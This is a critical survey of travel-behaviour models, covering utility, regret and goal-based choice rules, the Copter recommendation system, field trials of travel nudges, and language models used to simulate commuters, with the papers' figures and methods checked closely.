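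Whether her objective has changed depends on what the modeller counts as part of it. She weighs emissions differently on the two mornings, but Hawkins and Armantalab distinguish lasting activation, which comes from a person's background and culture, from temporary activation by recent events. As with habit, a fixed reward function can cover both mornings if the state includes the conversation. A change in lasting activation is harder to cover this way, and they list how goals evolve over people's lives as an open question.

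The theory offers another explanation for Jane's Sunday plans. According to construal level theory, a related idea from psychology, people think about distant decisions in terms of values and identity, and about imminent ones in terms of practical details. Jane may therefore think about the environment when she plans next month's travel and about the timetable fifteen minutes before she leaves. Present bias predicts a reversal only when some costs or benefits are immediate, but a change of active goal could reverse her choice even when the timing of costs and benefits is the same for both options.

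The earlier idea that people want both the best option and some variety comes from a model by Swait and Marley. In it, a person maximises w × expected utility + (1 − w) × variety, where variety is measured by the entropy of her choices. This gives a logit rule with μ = w / (1 − w). If Jane weights the two equally, μ is 1 and she drives 62% of the time. If w is 0.9, μ is 9 and she drives 99% of the time.

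Hawkins and Armantalab cite three studies in which goal-based models fitted better than their competitors. In two of them, the competitors included models that allowed tastes to differ between people. The model in the third assumed that people maximise utility but rule out any option whose regret exceeds a limit, and it fitted better than models based on utility alone or regret alone. These results are promising, but Hawkins and Armantalab acknowledge that there have been few applications. Goals are also hard to observe, and Hawkins and Armantalab warn that researchers can overfit by choosing goals to suit the data.

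### Attitudes, norms and the theory of planned behaviour

The theory of planned behaviour, which the psychologist Icek Ajzen developed, has a longer history in travel research. It explains behaviour through a person's intention, which depends on her attitude to the behaviour, the social pressure she perceives, and how easy she thinks the behaviour would be. Researchers often estimate a weighted sum:

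intention = a₁ × attitude + a₂ × perceived norm + a₃ × perceived control

Suppose Jane rates taking the bus on seven-point scales. She gives it 6 for attitude. She gives it 2 for norm because her colleagues all drive, and 3 for control because she worries about missing her connection. With weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, her intention is 3.9. An app that guided her through the connection might raise control to 6 and intention to 4.8. Praising buses would raise her intention much less, because her attitude is already close to the top of the scale.

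The weights are fixed but the ratings can change, and the theory doesn't include a rule for how they change. Hawkins and Armantalab contrast its focus on stable influences with the shifting goals of goal pursuit theory. It can also be unclear whether attitudes cause behaviour or the reverse. Bus passengers may say in a survey that they like buses, but people can adjust their attitudes to fit what they already do, as Dijst and colleagues' uncomfortable driver shows.

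### Can a flexible rule fit anything?

A rule with more adjustable parts will usually fit past choices better, even if it describes people no better. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020), in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, tested whether prospect theory has this problem. For 50 gambles from an earlier experiment, they generated many imaginary sets of answers at random, requiring only that people prefer more money to less. A version of prospect theory with three parameters fitted the real answers almost as well as any model could. But it also fitted the imaginary ones quite well, so its success with real people is weaker evidence for the theory than it seems. Keeping only the two parameters for probability weighting gave almost the same fit to the real answers and ruled out many more of the imaginary ones.

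Counting parameters doesn't solve the problem, because models with the same number of parameters can differ in flexibility. Cueva simulated choices from two theories with two parameters each: expected utility theory, in which people use true probabilities, and a theory in which people can distort them. When expected utility had generated the data, AIC and BIC, two standard criteria that penalise a model for each parameter, selected it only 48% of the time, because the other theory was flexible enough to fit the noise. Cross-validation, which tests predictions on held-out data, was right 68% of the time. A criterion that penalises a model for the range of data it could have fitted was right 99% of the time.

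With that criterion, Cueva also favoured simple models of probability weighting over fuller versions of prospect theory. This supports Fudenberg and colleagues' result but isn't independent of it, since both analyses used gambles from the same experiment. Those gambles were for money, so the simpler models may not do as well for choices involving train delays.

The regret model has the same number of parameters as the plain logit, so this objection applies less to it, though Cueva's simulations show that models with the same number of parameters can differ in flexibility. Its defenders can also reply that the choice of rule can matter even when the difference in fit is small. Chorus and colleagues describe a study of Dutch commuters in which the regret model predicted a 27% share for a compromise route and the utility model predicted 23%. In another, of visitors to the Dolomites, the utility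 model predicted that an access fee would cut a route's share by 3.1%, and the regret model predicted 2.1%. In a study of company cars, the two models fitted about equally well, but their predicted market shares differed by more than five percentage points in 26% of cases.

Chorus and colleagues suggest using both models and looking for policies that do well under each. This is sensible for a city that has to decide now. A travel assistant can also run experiments, ideally ones where the rules predict different results. For example, it could show half its users a fast route and a middling one, and the other half those two routes plus a slow, cheap one. The plain logit predicts that the ratio of choices between the first two routes will be the same in both groups. Regret minimisation predicts that adding the slow route will raise the middling route's share relative to the fast route's. A nested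 logit that groups the middling and slow routes together, perhaps because both are buses, predicts that it will lower that relative share.

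## Planning trips that people will accept: the Copter travel assistant

Every decision rule described so far predicts what a person will choose from a given set of options. A travel assistant also has to generate the options and decide which one to suggest. Mohan and colleagues designed Copter (Collaborative Optimization and Planning for Transportation Energy Reduction) to do all three, as their own answer to the objection that planners can't use human models from games to influence everyday choices.

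The researchers wanted each suggestion to be acceptable, timely and compelling, but their work deals mainly with acceptability. Copter always sends its message 15 minutes before the person would have to leave, and they left the choice of wording to later research. They also wanted to avoid the payments that earlier systems relied on. Tripod, for example, gave travellers points to spend at local businesses.

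### From possible modes to one recommendation

Copter starts with a trip that Jane usually drives and works through six steps.

1. It lists the other modes she could use. If she can walk but has no bicycle, these are walking, the bus and the subway.
2. It turns the list into permitted patterns, such as walking all the way, or walking to a bus and then from the bus to the office. This excludes impossible trips, such as getting off a bus and onto a bicycle.
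3. For each pattern, it finds the fastest route.
4. It estimates how much energy each route would save, using a model of the city's traffic.
5. It estimates the probability that Jane would adopt each route if Copter recommended it.
6. It recommends the route for which adoption probability × energy saved is highest.

An ordinary route planner gives every stretch of road or track a weight and looks for the route with the lowest total. Acceptability doesn't fit this method because it depends partly on things like household income, which aren't properties of any stretch of road. Copter therefore finds the routes first and scores them afterwards. But it scores only one route per pattern, so if the fastest bus trip involves two changes and a direct bus takes three minutes longer, Copter never scores the direct bus.

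### Acceptability as a ratio of probabilities

To score a route, Mohan and colleagues start from the ratio that the logit rule gives for any two options, here the recommended mode r and the usual mode u:

Pr(r) / Pr(u) = e^(V(r) − V(u))

Taking logarithms gives what they call the switching gain:

V(r) − V(u) = ln [Pr(r) / Pr(u)]

In the earlier example, Jane took the bus with probability 38% and drove with probability 62%. The logarithm of 0.38/0.62 is about −0.5, which is the difference between the bus's −1.5 and the car's −1.0. An assistant that has these probabilities therefore doesn't need a figure for how much she dislikes each minute on a bus.

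They considered three measures of acceptability: the switching gain, the ratio Pr(r)/Pr(u) before taking the logarithm, and Pr(r) alone. The ratio, which they call the odds, best predicted the answers in a survey of drivers. The fitted model of adoption is:

P(adopt) = 1 / (1 + e^−(−1.065 + 1.780 × odds))

In their example, a driver lives in a neighbourhood where 50% of people drive to a certain destination, 40% take public transport and 10% walk. Her odds are 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 for public transport and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for walking. The formula gives a 59% chance that she adopts a public transport recommendation and a 33% chance that she adopts a walking one.

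Copter then recommends whichever of them has the larger expected energy saving. Suppose walking would save a litre of fuel. If the bus would save 0.7 litres, its expected saving is 0.41 litres and walking's is 0.33, so Copter recommends the bus. If the bus would save only 0.5 litres, its expected saving falls to 0.29, and Copter recommends walking even though she will probably ignore the message. Mohan and colleagues recognise that recommending the option a traveller is more likely to accept might work better, since some change is better than none, but they left this to be tested in a real deployment.

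The 1.780 is probably a misprint. A later table in the same paper gives the model's coefficient as 2.1587, and *On Influencing Individual Behavior for Reducing Transportation Energy Expenditure*, an earlier version of the work by Mohan, Yan and colleagues, gives 2.159. In the later table, 1.780 appears in the next column, for a larger model that includes personality traits, so someone may have copied the wrong cell. Mohan, Rakha and Klenk kept both numbers in the journal version. With 2.159, the adoption probabilities become 66% and 35%, and the bus has to save at least 53% as much fuel as walking, instead of 56%, to rank above it.

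### One day of travel from each person

Copter gets its probabilities from a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. Mohan and colleagues trained it on 78,380 trips by 4,889 Los Angeles residents, who each kept a one-day travel diary. For each trip, the forest uses the distance; the person's household, education, work and income; the cars and bicycles available; and whether the person had walked, cycled or used public transport in the past week. On held-out trips, its F1 score was 0.88 for seven travel modes and 0.94 for three broad categories.

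Those scores may be too high. The data contain 16 trips per person for a single day. Mohan and colleagues say they held out a fifth of the data for testing, but not whether they kept each person's trips together. If they split the data trip by trip, the forest could be trained on a commuter's drive to work and tested on her drive home.

A more serious problem is that distance is the only feature of the trip itself that the forest uses. It ignores travel time and cost, so it gives Jane the same probability of taking the bus whether the ride takes 38 minutes or 90. Mohan and colleagues present Copter as having an explicit causal model of people's decisions. The choice theory behind it treats time and cost as causes, but the working system leaves them out, so it only partly addresses their complaint about missing causes.

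Copter does less to address the complaint that human models hold objectives fixed. Its model was fitted to one-day travel diaries, which don't show people's preferences changing over time. Copter's estimate for Jane could rise after a week of bus trips, because recent travel is one of its inputs, but the rule that turns those inputs into probabilities doesn't change after the researchers fit it.

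### What 49 drivers said they would do

To test whether acceptability predicts adoption, Mohan and colleagues recruited 49 regular drivers in the Los Angeles area and paid each $30 for two surveys. In the first, the drivers described trips they often made. In the second, each driver saw ten suggestions for changing those trips, with a map and the departure and arrival times, and rated on a seven-point scale how likely they were to accept each one. The suggestions included public transport, driving more slowly, leaving 15 minutes later and, for short trips, walking or cycling. A rating of "slightly likely" or higher counted as adoption.

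This is a stated preference study, which records what people say they would choose. Researchers infer revealed preferences from what people do.

The answers support the adoption model only weakly. Acceptability explained 7.5% of the variation in the seven-point ratings and 6.4% in the yes-or-no version. Allowing for each driver's general willingness to accept suggestions raised the first figure to 38%, so the answers depended much more on the driver than on how acceptable the suggestion was. The effect of acceptability came from suggestions with odds above 0.5, which were at most a tenth of the total. Below that level, ratings were spread evenly whatever the odds.

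If the drivers had used the logit rule to choose between their usual trip and the suggestion, each extra point of switching gain would have raised the log-odds of adoption by one. The increase estimated from the survey was 0.104. Errors in the forest's probabilities would shrink this estimate, but a tenfold shortfall suggests that the drivers' answers had little to do with the utilities Copter attributes to them.

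The formula also gives hopeless suggestions too high a chance of being accepted. When the odds are zero, meaning that nobody like Jane makes such a trip on foot, it still gives a 26% chance that she will start walking. Mohan and colleagues think the drivers were probably optimistic when asked about greener ways to travel.

They also gave the drivers a 17-item questionnaire on susceptibility to persuasion. Adding all the items raised the share of variation explained by measured traits to 22% for the ratings and 33% for the yes-or-no answers. Two items stood out, one about keeping appointments and one about doing favours. But with 17 items and the paper's loosest significance threshold, 10%, one or two would probably stand out by chance.

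### The Los Angeles simulation

Mohan and colleagues then put the adoption model into a detailed traffic simulation covering most of Los Angeles County. They assumed Copter could reach 10% of drivers in the morning and evening peaks, or about 6% of traffic over the longer periods they measured. Each of these drivers either took Copter's recommendation or drove as usual, with probabilities set by the model.

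| | Morning | Evening |
|---|---|---|
| Change in fuel used | −4.6% | −3.5% |
| Change in congestion delay | −20% | −14% |
| Share of reached travellers still using a car | 54% | 53% |

The 95% confidence interval for the morning fuel saving runs from 3.6% to 5.6%, but it covers only the variation between simulation runs. A much larger uncertainty is whether almost half of the drivers would really leave their cars at home. When the researchers made every driver they reached switch to walking, fuel use fell by 9%. The saving therefore seems to be roughly proportional to the number of people who switch, so if only 5% of the drivers reached did so, it would be a little under 0.5%.

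Some of the savings Copter counts might have happened without it. Suppose the 50/40/10 split describes how one person varies her own travel. She already takes the bus on 40% of mornings, so a message with a 59% chance of adoption adds only 19 points, and counting all 59 overstates its effect about threefold. If the split instead describes three groups of people who never vary, a driver never takes the bus, and the odds of 0.8 reflect other people's choices, not hers. The forest partly avoids the mistake of applying group odds to an individual because its inputs include last week's travel. For many of the 49 drivers' trips, it put the probability of driving close to 1.

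An assistant could measure its influence directly by sending messages on a random half of mornings. If Jane drove on 98% of mornings without a message and 95% of mornings with one, the messages would be changing her choice on 3% of those mornings, whatever she said in a survey. Mohan and colleagues considered Copter ready for deployment through the travel app TripGo, but their results come only from the survey and the simulation.

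### Field trials of travel nudges

Copter's messages are nudges, small changes to how a choice is presented that neither force people nor alter the costs much. Kristal and Whillans (2019), in *What we can learn from five naturalistic field experiments*, tested nudges on 68,915 airport employees. The nudges were letters and emails about carpooling, vouchers for a free bus trial, follow-up letters and personalised travel plans. In four of the five experiments, the effect was statistically equivalent to zero, which means the data ruled out anything but a small effect.

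The travel plans most resemble Copter's recommendations. Employees who received a plan drove to work alone on 0.61 fewer days on average, compared with 0.62 fewer days for those who didn't. But the plans came only once, rather than fifteen minutes before each commute, so the result doesn't rule out that better-timed plans would have an effect.

Across all five experiments, Kristal and Whillans counted 29 fewer people driving alone. Even that looks too high, because it includes 22 people from the free bus trial, the difference between the 54 who changed their travel in the treated group and the 32 who did in the control group. But the treated group was about twice as large (4,781 people compared with 2,453), so the share who changed was slightly lower in that group, at 1.1% compared with 1.3%.

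The carpooling letters show that early signs of interest can be misleading. The version that led the most recipients to visit the website (1.1%) produced the fewest registrations (0.14%). The ratings in the Copter survey are further from real behaviour than website visits are.

Kristal and Whillans, in *Some of the difficulties of driving behavior change*, suggest two reasons for the failures. Nudges work best on choices that people make once and then forget, such as joining a pension scheme, whereas commuting is a daily habit. And much of the benefit of driving less, such as faster roads and cleaner air, appears only if many others do the same. An editorial in the journal that published the experiments, quoted by Young for the British Psychological Society, warned that many unsuccessful nudges may have gone unpublished.

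A more recent trial, reported in *Nudging employees for greener mobility* (Kirakozian, Chiappini and Arfaoui, 2025), had better results. It followed 845 employees of 89 French firms over 54 weeks. A moral appeal, a message about the risk of loss, and a combination of the two each significantly reduced the use of polluting vehicles, and the effects persisted. The other nudges had no effect and, surprisingly, neither did money. Testing many treatments increases the chance that one will seem to work by luck, but luck is a less likely explanation here than if the three successful treatments had been unrelated, because they used the same two messages. The effect was smaller for people who lived further from work.

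*Transport Pricing to Promote E-biking and Reduce Externalities* (Roth, Schwab and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in Switzerland that tracked 1,085 people by GPS. A financial incentive based on each trip's costs and benefits to other people reduced those external costs by 6.9%, or 78 francs per person a year.

The largest effect comes from Beijing, where a map app rewards low-carbon trips. Liu, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Demand-side decarbonisation at scale via MaaS-integrated carbon incentives*, compared 632,376 participants with about twice as many similar users who hadn't joined. The two groups had followed similar trends before enrolment. Afterwards, the low-carbon share of participants' trips rose by 20.3 percentage points relative to the comparison group, even though rewards averaged only about 8 yuan a month per active participant. This estimate is less trustworthy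 than the smaller Swiss one because people chose when to join, and some might have joined because they were about to travel differently anyway, for example after changing jobs or selling a car.

Together, the trials suggest that messages alone sometimes work, but that nobody should expect the 26% minimum in Copter's formula. Other researchers at least make some allowance for the gap between what people say they will do and what they do. In *Promoting Sustainable Travel Decisions through Health and Active Lifestyle Messaging*, Anne, Liu and colleagues found that a message about air pollution roughly quadrupled the odds that survey respondents would choose the bus. They assumed that half of the stated change would happen when they estimated the national benefit, but the airport experiments give little reason to think that half is the right number.

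*EnRoute* (2026), which evaluates an app for greener shopping and travel, found that respondents said they were much less willing to change how they travel than how they shop. They most often blamed limited public transport. This agrees with the Beijing results, where people responded more in areas with better access to transit.

Newer methods make hypothetical choices more like real ones. *Mobility Behaviour of Immigrants in Canada* (2026) describes an app that records people's trips, then asks whether they would switch to an alternative based on the times of one of those trips. The researchers fitted a single model to about 622 of these answers and to the choices the app recorded. In *Nudging urban travellers towards greener travel modes*, Wang, Hancock and Solernou (2026) had people choose between a taxi and a bus in virtual reality. Neither method shows whether people will act on a suggestion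 in everyday travel.

### Why estimates can fail once the messages start

Even a perfect record of how people travelled before Copter could be a poor guide to how they travel once Copter is in use. The economist Robert Lucas made the general argument, now called the Lucas critique, in 1976. Forecasters were using people's behaviour under one policy to predict what would happen under another. Lucas objected that people's decisions depend partly on the policy and on what they expect from it, so a new policy can change the pattern the forecast relies on. For example, families may save most of a tax rebate if rebates are rare, but spend more of it once they expect one every year.

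In Copter's case, the travel diaries record choices that no assistant was trying to influence. Jane might read the first message with interest but be dismissing them unread by the fortieth. In Beijing, the estimated rise in low-carbon travel fell from 20.4 points in the month of enrolment to 12.8 points eight months later, although the rewards continued. By then, a forecast based on the first month would have been about 60% too high.

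The messages can also corrupt Copter's inputs. Suppose that, among people otherwise like Jane, those who used public transport last week take it on 40% of trips and drive on the rest, while those who didn't take it on 2%. Copter persuades Jane to take one bus. The forest then puts her in the first group, which raises her odds of taking public transport from 0.02 to 0.67 and her predicted chance of adoption from 26% to 53%. But people in the diaries had chosen the bus for their own reasons, and many probably liked it. Jane took one trip at Copter's request, which may not have changed her at all. Heckman described the same confusion between habit and lasting taste, but here the planner's own message causes it.

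Liu and colleagues had a similar problem when estimating the carbon savings in Beijing. They trained a random forest on participants' trips before enrolment, with trip duration as one of the inputs, and used it to predict which mode people would have used later if they had not enrolled. After people enrolled, their trips became 7.4 minutes longer on average, probably because some had switched to slower modes. If someone took a bus instead of driving, the prediction was therefore based on the duration of the bus ride, not the drive it replaced. For this reason, Liu and colleagues present their figure of about 94,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year as a scenario, not a measured effect.

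Large numbers of users would create another difficulty. If thousands of drivers switched to the bus, the roads would become faster and the buses more crowded. Some bus passengers might then start driving, as in a routing game. The Los Angeles simulation did not capture this reaction because it let only the drivers who received messages change mode.

Lucas's remedy was to base forecasts on things a policy doesn't change, such as people's tastes. McFadden's BART forecast, which used weights from before the railway opened, shows that this can work. But the remedy doesn't help if the messages themselves change Jane's tastes.

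### An assistant that learns from each reply

A planner can also keep learning after it starts sending suggestions. Sundaresan (2023), in *User Modeling for Prosocial Nudging with Reinforcement Learning*, designed an assistant that does this for microtransit, a public service of shared vehicles that people book on demand. The service, in Wilson, North Carolina, completed about 18,000 of 25,000 ride requests a month. The same vehicles could carry more people if some riders walked further to a shared pick-up point. Sundaresan considered raising prices at busy times unethical because many riders are poor.

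The assistant suggests different walking distances to learn how far each rider will walk in sun or rain, and in the morning, afternoon or evening. If a rider refuses, it asks again and gives a reason, for example that the walk would help a senior citizen on the same trip. It also learns which reasons persuade each rider.

Sundaresan tested the assistant on five simulated riders built with ACT-R, a cognitive architecture (a general psychological theory in the form of software). In ACT-R, each possible action has a utility that moves towards the reward the action brings, through exponential smoothing with weight α, as in the day-to-day models of drivers' memory.

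The simulated rider usually takes the action with the higher utility, with some random noise. With the value of α used here, 0.01, it takes about 100 acceptances for the utility of accepting to move 63% of the way to its reward. The rewards are:

accept: (1/a) × o × p × m × (1 − q)

reject: a × (1 − o) × (1 − p) × (1 − m) × q

Here a is how far the walk exceeds the rider's limit, as a fraction of that limit. The other quantities, which run from 0 to 1, are her interest in other people's outcomes (o), how much she cares about the total for everyone (p), her mood (m) and the urgency of her trip (q). For a moderate rider, o is 0.45 and p is 0.5. If the walk is 50% longer than her limit and her mood and urgency are both 0.5, accepting scores 0.11 and rejecting scores 0.03. If urgency rises to 0.9, accepting scores 0.02 and rejecting scores 0.06.

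Sundaresan set out to shape riders' preferences instead of taking them as fixed. But in the simulation, each rider's walking limits, o and p never change. The rider learns what accepting is worth to her, and the assistant learns about the rider. This is still a fixed-objective model by the definition used for game models, although unlike Copter's, it keeps adjusting to what people do.

The riders' behaviour is also only as realistic as the formula behind it. One of the five is an altruistic woman in her early seventies, with o and p both at 0.99. If the assistant asks her to walk twice her limit when her mood is 0.5 and her trip's urgency is 0.9, her reward for accepting is still about a thousand times her reward for refusing. The assistant's own reward is the distance that riders agree to walk, so it has an incentive to ask her to walk as far as possible.

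## Language models as simulated travellers

Sundaresan's simulated riders followed a researcher's formula, but a language model can simulate a traveller without one. Its training text includes a lot of writing by and about commuters, so a researcher can describe Jane in words, list her recent trips and ask the model how she will travel today. The researcher doesn't have to decide beforehand whether Jane maximises utility, avoids regret or repeats what she did yesterday.

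A simulated traveller of this kind has a persona, which describes in words what the person cares about and how she decides, and a memory, which records her past trips and how they went. Before each trip, a program combines the persona and some of the memories into a prompt, and the language model outputs a choice. The program then adds the trip's result to the memory.

Suppose Jane remembers that a crash made yesterday's drive take 55 minutes. The model will probably predict that she drives again if her persona describes someone who isn't bothered by a single bad morning, but it may predict that she takes the bus if the persona describes someone who hates delays. The persona plays roughly the same role as the weights in a utility function.

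### Rewriting a persona until it fits

Liu and colleagues (a different group from the one that studied Beijing's travel rewards) developed a way to learn the persona from a person's choices. They used GPT-4o both to play the traveller and to correct the persona. The simulated traveller always sees a short record of the last four trips and a longer one of the last 24, so only the persona changes. After each day, the correcting agent works through five steps:

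1. It replays the last eight days with the current persona and compares the predictions with what the person did.
2. For each wrong prediction, it writes a note on what in the persona might have caused the error.
3. It looks for common themes in the notes and drafts several alternative edits.
4. It applies each edit, which produces several candidate personas.
5. It replays the eight days with each candidate. If the best one makes fewer errors than the current persona, it merges that candidate with a summary of up to 80 days, so that a few odd days don't dominate. Otherwise it keeps the current persona.

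Liu and colleagues call the notes "pseudo-gradients" because they suggest how to change a paragraph, much as a gradient in ordinary machine learning shows which way to adjust each number in a model to reduce its errors.

The method makes some assumptions about how people decide. The published personas all have the same three parts: a rule for recent trips, a rule for long-run experience and a rule for combining them. But the rules themselves can vary a lot. For example, one participant's persona sticks to the expressway unless the other road has been better for five trips in a row.

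### How well the personas predicted route choices

The data came from an experiment in which 15 people chose between an expressway and a local road 160 times. Nine had one local road as their alternative and six had another. The expressway was fast when empty but slowed sharply as more drivers used it, taking 16 minutes with seven drivers, 24 with eight and 73 with eleven. A local road with four drivers took just under 16 minutes, so seven drivers on the expressway and four on each local road is a user equilibrium.

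Liu and colleagues trained the personas on the first 80 rounds and tested them on the last 80. They compared the personas with three other kinds of language-model traveller. One had a memory but no persona. Another kept a smoothed estimate of each road's travel time, as the day-to-day models of drivers' memory do. The third updated its estimate only after a surprising trip and otherwise tended to repeat its previous choice.

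| Simulated traveller | Choices predicted correctly | Similarity to the person's switching pattern | Average error in traffic on each road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned persona | 65.5% | 0.974 | 40.0% |
| Memory only | 54.9% | 0.945 | 42.3% |
| Smoothed travel times | 41.3% | 0.963 | 81.3% |
| Surprise and habit | 41.1% | 0.970 | 78.9% |

The learned personas did best on every measure, but the methods they were compared with were weak, and two did worse than random guessing. A much simpler rule is to predict that each person will keep taking whichever road they used more in the first half. On the route shares that Liu and colleagues published, that rule gets about 62.4% of the second-half choices right, only three percentage points fewer than the personas. It also uses no data from after round 80, while the simulated travellers were given the person's recent trips.

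The two theory-based travellers did poorly, but this is weak evidence against theory. Both had F1 scores below 0.03 for two people who took the local road in more than 90% of test rounds, so their predictions can hardly have reflected those people's habits. A fairer test would fit a habit model, such as the logit rule with a repetition bonus, to each person's first 80 choices.

The similarity scores compare how often a person switches after a bad trip and how often they stay after a good one. The scores depend only on the ratio between these two rates, so a high score does not show that the rates themselves are close. Someone who switches after 20% of bad trips and stays after 40% of good ones would match perfectly with someone whose rates are 40% and 80%. This helps explain how a method that predicted 41% of choices correctly could score 0.970.

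The traffic errors come from runs in which every method received the real traffic from previous rounds. An average error of 40% is large, although with so few drivers it often means misplacing only one or two of them. Liu and colleagues also ran a version in which the simulated travellers learned from the traffic their own choices created. The simulated traffic followed the general trend with some lags, but this result appears only as a graph. A planner would care most about this kind of run, because forecasts have to be made before the real traffic is known.

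### Did the method track how people learn?

Six of the 15 people changed their mix of routes substantially between the two halves. Liu and colleagues write that their method consistently outperformed the others for these people, but it had the best F1 score for four of them and the second best for the other two. One person went from taking the local road on 90% of rounds to 40%, and the best score for that person was only 0.46.

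Liu and colleagues' main example of evolving behaviour is a participant who took the expressway on 74% of rounds in the first half and 48% in the second. The first persona for this person described a preference for the expressway and strong reactions to recent delays. By the end of training, the persona no longer mentioned the expressway and included advice against overreacting to isolated bad trips. They interpret this change as the person's strategy maturing.

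The change in the text fits the later change in behaviour. But the text is GPT-4o's explanation of its own prediction errors, and other explanations might have produced the same predictions, as Armstrong and Mindermann's result on rewards suggests. Training stopped at round 80, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method could rewrite a persona quickly enough to follow someone who was changing during the test. Continuing the daily corrections through the second half, and predicting each choice before using it for training, would test this.

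### Risky routes and snowy mornings

Two studies from 2026 tested newer models on travel decisions without this kind of day-to-day training. Han and colleagues had GPT-5 play 3,000 travellers of ten types, such as a cautious retired worker on the way to hospital and a vlogger who enjoys uncertainty. Each traveller chose between two routes with the same average travel time, one of which was more variable.

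When both routes were certain to meet a 45-minute limit and arriving earlier counted as a gain, 63 to 68% took the steady route. When neither route could meet a 30-minute limit and arriving late counted as a loss, 25 to 48% did. Prospect theory predicts this pattern.

The researchers had written each type's attitude to risk into the prompt, and five of the ten types gave the same answer every time in the gain cases. The shift between gains and losses is more interesting because the prompt didn't dictate it, but it could be explained more simply by a preference for arriving on time than by prospect theory. In every loss case, the variable route had the better chance of arriving on time, so a traveller who only wanted to be on time would always choose it. Its share also grew with that advantage. 52% of travellers chose it when it had an 80% chance of being on time and the steady route had a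 70% chance, and 75% chose it when the chances were 30% and zero. Testing pairs of routes with equal chances of being on time would separate the two explanations.

Han and colleagues then fitted prospect theory to the simulated choices and used it to predict the results of a 2011 experiment with real people. The total squared error was 0.0682, lower than the 0.0812 from parameters that researchers had estimated from people. About nine-tenths of this error came from one of the four reference points, where the predicted shares were off by about 18 percentage points. GPT-5's training text may include the 2011 study, whose design the new scenarios follow.

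In *An Agentic Approach for Active Data Collection, Travel Behavior Modeling* (Ahmadi, Jiao and colleagues, 2026), a chatbot showed 92 Montreal students pictures of five kinds of weather and asked how they would commute in each. The share choosing public transport rose from 18% for the sunny picture to 45% for the snowy one. The researchers then asked nine language models, with 2 to 35 billion parameters, to predict the 454 answers.

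| Method | Five travel modes | Active or non-active travel |
|---|---|---|
| Logit model | 44.7% | 81.2% |
| Random forest | 69.6% | 88.8% |
| Gemma 4 12B, without usual travel habits | 64.6% | 73.0% |
| Gemma 4 12B, with usual travel habits | 69.9% | 73.5% |

The best language model matched the random forest on the five modes without any training on the students' answers, which could be very useful to a city with little survey data. But its score is the highest of 36 combinations of model and prompt, all tested on the same answers, and the margin of error is about four points. At the other extreme, a three-billion-parameter Llama model scored 12.7% with one prompt, below the 20% expected from random guessing. On the simpler question of whether a student would travel actively, every language model working from text alone did worse than the logit model.

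Telling a model how a student usually travels improved its predictions more consistently than anything else, and raised one small model's accuracy from 41% to 64%. About ten worked examples also helped, and giving some models the weather pictures brought the top score to 71.5%. Asking a model to predict as a transport expert generally worked better than asking it to play the student, which is some evidence against the idea of a simulated traveller.

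These scores don't show whether the models can predict the effect of weather. If a student usually takes the bus in winter, a model can predict the bus for the snowy picture from that fact alone. Ahmadi and colleagues could check this by comparing how much each mode's share changes between sunny and snowy weather in the predictions and in the students' answers.

### The trade-offs behind the choices

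Liu and colleagues review earlier work and report repeated mismatches between language models and people. The models' preferences and values can differ from people's, and the models respond less to changes in context than people do and follow different decision rules.

Weak responses to context are a particular problem for planning. In the earlier example, the logit rule gave Jane a 62% chance of driving, and each dollar of cost lowered utility by 0.1. Making her $2 bus free would reduce her chance of driving to 57%. A simulated Jane who cared half as much about cost could start at the same 62% but would fall only to 60%. The planner would then expect free buses to reduce driving by about half as much as they really would, even though its model correctly predicted how often Jane drives at the usual fare.

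*XChoice* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to look for such differences. It fits the same decision model to people's choices and to a language model's choices, then compares the weights. The test case was how 4,307 Americans divided a day among work, leisure, sleep and personal care, and other activities. The decision model assumes that each person chooses the minutes h to maximise:

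Σ over activities j of wⱼ × ln(hⱼ), where the minutes add up to 1,440

The best plan gives each activity a share of the day equal to its share of the total weight. With weights of 2 for work, 2 for leisure, 5 for sleep and 3 for everything else, a person would work for 2/12 of the day, or 240 minutes. The weights depend on traits such as age, earnings and whether the person lives with a spouse.

Claude 3.7 came closest to the human weights, with an average difference of 0.094, while Qwen 2.5 was furthest away at 0.189. Some effects went in opposite directions for humans and models. Living with a spouse lowered the human weight on work by 0.236 relative to other activities, but raised GPT-4o's by 0.046. Qi and colleagues then gave two models extracts from research on time use. GPT-4o's weights for people living with a spouse moved much closer to the human ones, but DeepSeek-V3's, which had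 been fairly close, moved away.

Qi and colleagues set the weight on other activities to zero as a baseline. In their formula as printed, that would leave no time for those activities, but people spent 349 minutes a day on them, so the exact weights need checking.

The approach would be easy to apply to travel, where the weights on minutes and dollars have a clear meaning. A researcher could ask a simulated Jane to choose at many different fares and travel times, fit the logit rule to her answers, and see whether she values her time at something like $12 an hour. Comparing her answers with real people's would still require data on their choices at different fares, which a city that has always charged $2 may not have.

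### Models trained on psychology experiments

Researchers can train one language model on data from very many people instead of learning a persona for each person. The best-known example is Centaur, which Binz and colleagues presented in *Nature* in 2025. They built it by further training Llama 3.1 70B, a general language model, on Psych-101, a collection of psychology experiments written out as text. According to Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, the data cover more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 tasks, and Centaur outperformed the best specialised model for every task.

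Binz and colleagues also reported that Centaur predicted people's choices when a familiar task had a new cover story or a changed structure, and in some kinds of task absent from its training. These results are better evidence of generalisation than success with new participants in old tasks. However, the tasks still differ considerably from commuting, where people spend their own money and time and repeat the choice for years.

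The main dispute about Centaur is whether it explains human cognition. Its creators first presented it as a unified model of human cognition, then softened that claim in the published paper. Pirolli argues that it leads away from a theory of cognition and towards a model of behaviour "sans cognition". *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also questions the inference that a model which reproduces people's decisions shares the mental processes behind them. Travel planning doesn't require a theory of the mind, but it does require knowing whether the model's predictions will stay accurate when fares change.

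### Is accurate prediction enough?

Hawkins and Armantalab recall a committee chair who predicted that AI systems trained on big data would make the traditional structure of travel models obsolete. If a system reliably predicts what people will do, a planner may not need to know why they do it. This is reasonable for some jobs, such as using passenger counts from previous snowy days to forecast how many people will take the bus next time it snows on a Tuesday.

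The method by Zhao and colleagues, which uses words to adapt a utility formula to each person, picked the right mode for 81% of Swiss trips, compared with 61% for a logit model, but its probabilities were worse. On cross-entropy, which penalises a method for giving a low probability to what people chose, lower scores are better. The method scored 1.09 and the logit model 0.84, while giving each of the three modes an equal chance would score 1.10. Such cautious probabilities wouldn't suit a planner like Copter, which multiplies the chance that Jane will switch by the energy saved, though Zhao and colleagues suggest that they may suit uncertain human decisions.

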